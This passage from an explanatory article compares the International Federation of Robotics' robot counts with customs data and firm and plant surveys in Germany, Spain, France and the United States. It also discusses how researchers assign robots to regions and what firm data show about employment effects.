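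Both trade measures also miss robots that a country makes for itself. South Korea installed an average of 19,517 robots a year by the IFR's count, but its net imports averaged 3,391. The measures now have the same problem in China, where domestic manufacturers supply more than half of new robots, according to the IFR.

Leone collected the locations of 603 sales branches from the websites of the ten largest robot sellers and found a correlation of 0.75 between a country's number of branches and its number of robots in the IFR data. The branch counts don't depend on what suppliers report to the IFR, but they provide only a loose test of the IFR data because some branches can sell far more robots than others.

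Import values are most useful for countries that buy nearly all their robots abroad. Their correlation with IFR data is 0.97 for the Czech Republic and 0.93 for Poland, and researchers who get similar results from both sources in these countries can be more confident in them. But customs data don't include the buyer's industry, so researchers can't use them to check whether the IFR has assigned the right number of robots to Czech car plants.

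## What firms and plants report in Spain, France, Germany and the United States

Companies that use robots know which factory each robot went to, which customs data don't show. Economists now have firm-level data for several countries, from surveys or from customs and tax records. They can use these data to check estimates of how many robots a country has and how those robots are distributed among industries, firms and places. The IFR counts robots by country and industry but not by firm or region, so researchers who spread its national counts over regions have to make assumptions about how robots are distributed among firms and regions.

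No source tests all of this well:

| Source | Number of robots | Spread across industries | Spread across firms and places |
|---|---|---|---|
| German plant survey | Yes, with wide margins of error | Yes | Across plants |
| Spanish firm survey | No | Roughly, from the share of firms with robots | Across firms |
| French customs and other records | No, too many gaps | Roughly, from the number of firms with robots | Across firms |
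| US plant survey | Plants report it, but the published tables omit it | Roughly, from the share of plants with robots | Across plants and places |

Germany is therefore the only one of the four countries with a direct check on the IFR's count.

### Half as many robots in Germany

The research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency surveys about 15,500 workplaces a year for its IAB Establishment Panel. In 2019 its interviewers asked whether a plant had used robots in the past five years, how many it had in each year from 2014 to 2018, and how many it had bought in 2018. They accepted estimates, because some managers in a trial run didn't know the exact number. Plümpe and Stegmaier (2022), in *Micro Data on Robots from the IAB Establishment Panel*, scaled the answers up to the whole country and compared them with the IFR's figures:

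| Germany, 2018 | Plant survey | 95% interval | IFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in use | 108,666 | 83,178–134,152 | 215,795 |
| New robots | 22,322 | 16,018–28,625 | 26,723 |
| Manufacturing's share of robots in use | 75% | – | 85% |
| Manufacturing's share of new robots | 62% | – | 93% |

The survey gives half as many robots in use as the IFR but nearly as many new ones. Plümpe and Stegmaier take this as a sign that the IFR overestimates the stock, since only the stock depends on the assumption that robots last 12 years. They are probably right about that, but the two sources agree less on new robots than their totals suggest. The shares in the table imply about 13,800 new robots in manufacturing in the survey and 24,900 in the IFR data. The totals are close only because the survey has about 8,500 new robots outside manufacturing, compared with about 1,900 in the IFR data.

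The survey's count of new robots in manufacturing is 44% below the IFR's, and its count of robots in use is 56% below. The assumed service life affects only the count of robots in use, so it can't explain the gap in new robots. If the IFR's count of new robots is right, and the survey missed old and new robots at the same rate, the IFR's count of manufacturing robots in use would be about 25% too high, not double the true number. The margins of error are too wide to put much weight on the 25%, but it shows that much of the gap in robots in use could have causes other than the assumed service life.

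The IFR's assumed robot lifespan would explain the whole gap only if robots actually lasted four to six years, depending on whether one uses the IFR's 2018 installations or its 12-year average. Some respondents told interviewers that robots in car plants last three to five years. Better evidence comes from electronics, food, and the industry that makes glass, ceramics and cement. The survey found about 10,700 robots in these industries, compared with 19,900 in the IFR data, but the numbers of new robots were similar, as would happen if the assumed lifespan were too long.

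Researchers could also use the survey to estimate directly how many robots plants retire, by adding the 2018 purchases to the 2017 stock and subtracting the 2018 stock. Plümpe and Stegmaier used this calculation only to check for contradictory answers, which they found at eight plants.

The survey's robot total is too low because 60 of the 616 plants that used robots didn't say how many they had in 2018. Plants with more than 5,000 employees were 48 percentage points more likely to leave the number out than the smallest plants. This matters because a few plants own most of the robots. Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier (2023), in *Robot Adoption at German Plants*, estimate that the top 5% of robot users have 52% of the stock. Among manufacturers that use robots, the median plant has two. When interviewers went back to 36 larger plants that had given no number, nine supplied one and 23 still didn't.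 Two of the nine had more than 100 robots each.

Re-exports have the opposite effect. Robots re-exported from Germany inflate the IFR's figures for both new robots and the stock, but no German plant reports using them.

Car and car-parts plants account for about three-quarters of the national gap. The IFR counts about 108,000 robots in these plants in Germany, four times the survey's number and a difference of roughly 80,000. All the explanations predict a large gap in this industry, because car plants are among the biggest workplaces, their managers reported short robot lives, and integrators build many robot cells for carmakers. The comparison therefore can't show how much each explanation contributes.

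Farms are the opposite case, with 7% of the robots in the survey and less than 1% in the IFR data. Plümpe and Stegmaier estimate 1,200 new robots on farms, while the IFR recorded five from 2015 to 2018. They call the IFR's figure implausible and suggest that suppliers didn't know the customer's industry or that the compliance rule hid it. A simpler explanation is that the two sources count different machines. The interviewers' definition included service robots, so a dairy farmer could count a milking robot, while the IFR's figures here cover only industrial robots. The survey's estimate is also uncertain because it rests on 16 robot users in farming and forestry.

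Plümpe and Stegmaier found a correlation of 0.98 between robot density in the IFR data and in the German survey across manufacturing industries, and 0.85 when they included other industries. The 0.98 is limited evidence of agreement because it covers only about eight broad groups and would stay the same if every IFR figure were halved. The car industry accounts for half of the IFR's German robot stock but only a quarter of the survey's. The survey therefore supports the IFR's ranking of manufacturing industries, but the IFR may greatly exaggerate the car industry's lead.

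### Spanish firms that use robots

The Spanish survey, the Encuesta Sobre Estrategias Empresariales (ESEE), covers about 1,900 manufacturing firms a year. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) uses its data for 1990 to 2016. Every four years, firms tick which systems they use in production from a list that includes "robotics". The ESEE therefore records whether a firm uses robots but not how many it has, and the question doesn't define a robot.

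The share of Spanish firms with robots rose from about 6% in 1990 to more than 20% in 2014. Among firms with more than 200 employees, it was about 60% in 2014. Koch and colleagues compared the shares in 20 industries with the IFR's robot stocks and judged that the two measures rank the industries similarly. Carmakers are at the top in both, while textiles, leather and printing are near the bottom.

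The IFR has one class for wood and furniture, so Koch and colleagues had to assign the same 419 robots to both industries. In the ESEE, however, 32% of furniture makers used robots in 2014, the second-highest share of any industry, compared with 4% of firms that make other wood products. Meat and drinks also share an IFR figure, 2,939 robots, although 9% of meat firms and 24% of drinks firms used robots. A study that relies on the IFR's classes would treat the industries in each pair as equally automated.

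A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a firm with one robot from a firm with 500, and some of the Spanish answers are hard to believe. Of the 644 Spanish firms that started using robots during the survey, 177 later stopped and 70 switched back and forth. In the German survey, only two plants gave up their robots between 2014 and 2018. The Spanish data cover a much longer period, so some firms surely did abandon robots, but others may have changed their answer only because a different manager filled in the form.

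Koch and colleagues checked firms' reports of robots against their investment in machinery. Firms invested more in machinery in the years before they first reported robots. The researchers assigned imaginary adoption years to closely similar firms that had never reported robots, and found no such rise. The reports therefore seem to identify real purchases, at least on average.

They also used the IFR's stocks to study firms without robots. Their main measure of how far robots had spread in each industry was the share of sales that went to firms with robots. By this measure, firms without robots lose about 10% of their jobs when firms with robots account for half of an industry's sales. The results were similar when they used the IFR's stock of robots instead, so for comparing Spanish industries over time, the IFR's figures led to the same conclusion as the firms' own reports.

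### French adopters and the limits of customs records

Nobody surveyed all French manufacturers about robots, so in *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) assembled a list of firms that bought them between 2010 and 2015. They found 598 robot buyers among 55,390 firms. These buyers were 1.1% of the firms but accounted for about 20% of manufacturing employment.

The list came from several sources. A trade association of machinery producers and importers named some of its members' customers, and the industry ministry had surveyed small and medium-sized firms among them. Tax files showed which smaller firms had used a special write-off for robots, and public records listed 40 that had received a robot subsidy. Customs records added firms that imported robots directly.

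The online appendix by Acemoglu and colleagues shows how incomplete each of these sources is. Customs records identified 275 of the 598 firms, so a study based on imports alone would have missed more than half of the known buyers. Customs records don't include firms that bought French robots or bought foreign robots through the producer's French subsidiary. Firms also had to itemise imports from other EU countries only if those imports, including other equipment and materials, totalled at least €460,000 in a year. Acemoglu and colleagues equate this to four or five robots, or about €100,000 each. That is roughly twice the average price of a robot in Germany in 2019, so some firms may have bought more than five robots without reaching the threshold.

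Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023) used customs records for 1994 to 2013 in *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*. They found 859 robot importers among 57,110 manufacturers. They left out firms that install and repair machinery, because some importers might have been integrators or dealers who resold the robots. They also left out firms with ten or fewer employees, which are more likely to fall below the reporting threshold.

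Their data leave out Peugeot and Renault, France's two biggest carmakers, because the statistical office has accounts only for each group as a whole, and the groups' membership changed over time. This may be one reason why their importers had only 8% of manufacturing employment among firms active throughout the period, compared with the 20% that Acemoglu and colleagues found.

Bonfiglioli and colleagues report a correlation of 0.79 between the number of robot importers in a French industry and the IFR's robot stock for that industry, excluding the car industry. That is fairly high, given that one measure counts firms and the other counts robots. It supports the IFR's broad ranking of French industries, but it can't be used to check the number of robots or the figures for the car industry, which usually has the most.

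Import records would work much worse for Germany, as Deng and colleagues point out, because Germany makes so many robots itself.

### American plants and the problem of regions

In 2018 the US Census Bureau added three questions on robots to its Annual Survey of Manufactures, which goes to about 50,000 plants. The Bureau asked how many robots each plant had in operation, how many it had bought that year and how much it had spent on robotic equipment. Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues (2023), in *The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments*, report that 9.8% of plants, with 22.5% of manufacturing employment, had robots in 2018, rising to 11.1% of plants, with 25.7% of employment, in 2019. The Bureau later revised its figures for both years.

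The tables in the Census Bureau's *Annual Survey of Manufactures Industrial Robotic Equipment*, which cover 2018 to 2021, give only the share of plants with robots, the share of workers in those plants, and spending. Without a total number of robots, they can't be used to check the IFR's American count directly.

The Census Bureau repeated its robot questions in the 2022 Economic Census and again published no total, according to its *Manufacturing Industrial Robotic Equipment* (2025). *The Robots Nobody Bought*, an article in the newsletter The Body Problem, reports that 6.4% of plants in the census had robots and that these plants employed a quarter of manufacturing workers. The share of plants is lower than in the annual survey, but the census may include more small plants, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that factories got rid of robots.

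Spending is a poor measure of how many robots plants buy. The same article puts manufacturers' yearly spending on robotic equipment at $3.9 billion. At the 2019 North American average price of $52,800, that would buy about 74,000 robots, but only 25,000 if plants included the whole cost of each system, which is about three times as much. The Census Bureau's *Capital Expenditures for Robotic Equipment* reports that all US businesses spent $12.96 billion in 2022. Retail is among the three biggest spenders, so this total probably includes many warehouse robots that the IFR doesn't class as industrial.

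It is unclear whether the Bureau still asks plants how many robots they have. According to *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* (Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues, 2025), the annual survey ended with the 2021 data, and the Bureau folded it into the new Annual Integrated Economic Survey in 2023.

The American data are most useful for testing how economists spread IFR counts over regions. Acemoglu and Restrepo popularised the usual method in *Robots and Jobs*. It gives each area a part of an industry's robots in proportion to its part of the industry's workers:

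robots assigned to an area = sum over industries of (area's share of the industry's workers × the industry's robots nationally).

Suppose an industry has 10,000 robots and 100,000 workers. An area with 5,000 of those workers is assigned 500 robots, even if its plants actually have 2,000 or none.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the real distribution is far more uneven. The top tenth of urban areas have over 77% of the robots, and half of the areas have almost none. Part of this reflects where factories are, so the researchers also compared plants within the same industry. In vehicle manufacturing, an average of 39% of plants used robots in the quarter of states with the highest rates, compared with less than 1% in the lowest quarter. However, this industry category includes aircraft and ships, so some of the difference may be between states that build cars and states that build aeroplanes,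 which the IFR's data would partly capture.

*Robot Hubs and the Use of Robotics in US Manufacturing Establishments* (Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues, 2025) identifies areas with unusually many robot users. It subtracts the national share of plants with robots in each industry from the local share, then averages the differences for each area. An area is a "robot hub" if its average is in the top quarter and there are data for at least 20 plants. Some areas will always be in the top quarter, so the existence of hubs proves little. It is more telling that areas with at least one integrator were 20 to 25 percentage points more likely to be hubs, because industry employment doesn't capture the presence of integrators. The paper also reports that a plant is more likely to have robots if others in the same area and industry do.

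Assigned numbers are still useful in research on cause and effect because they depend less than true counts do on local wages and growth, which influence where firms install robots. They can measure how exposed an area's industries are to robots, but they are bad estimates of how many robots the area has. A map of American robots based on them would largely show industrial employment.

The Census data aren't a perfect yardstick either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the answers of single-plant manufacturers that took part in both the plant survey and the Annual Business Survey, another Census survey that asks about robots:

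| Answer | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| No robots in either survey | 76.0% |
| Robots in both | 10.3% |
| Robots only in the Annual Business Survey | 9.9% |
| Robots only in the plant survey | 3.8% |

The answers match for 86% of firms, mostly because so few have robots. Of the firms that reported robots in either survey, only 43% reported them in both. The definitions differed, and the business survey asked about three years instead of one, so some firms whose answers differed answered both surveys correctly, but others must have made mistakes.

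Missing answers add to the uncertainty. In *Imputing Establishment Robotics Data*, Goldschlag, Jones and colleagues (2022) tried to use plants' state, industry, size and age to predict which ones had robots. The predictions were poor for individual plants but reasonably accurate when totaled by state or industry. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore used only the roughly 35,000 plants that had answered.

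### Jobs at adopters and at their competitors

Economists can use the IFR's data to find out whether employment falls in industries that install many robots, but they need firm-level data to find out which firms lose the jobs.

In France, Acemoglu and colleagues found that employment at firms that bought robots grew about 3.5% more than at similar firms between 2010 and 2015, when they gave larger firms more weight. This estimate is imprecise, and the true difference could be zero. A rise of 10 percentage points in robot adoption among a firm's competitors was associated with a 2.5% fall in the firm's own employment.

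Adopters had 20% of the hours worked, so their 3.5% gain adds 0.7% to manufacturing employment. To work out the loss at competitors, the researchers reduced the 20% to 15.6%, because adopters can't take customers from themselves. The loss is then 0.156 × 25%, or 3.9%, so manufacturing employment falls by 3.2% overall. Other versions of the calculation give falls of between 1.2% and 4.1%. All of them leave out any jobs that robots create elsewhere in the economy.

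Robots may not be the reason adopters grow. Bonfiglioli and colleagues found that French robot importers were already growing faster than other firms before their first import, and that their lead in employment growth faded afterwards. A firm with many orders may both hire workers and buy robots. The researchers therefore also measured each firm's exposure to robots by how many of its workers robots could replace and how well its industry suited automation, whether or not it had imported any, and found that the more exposed firms lost jobs.
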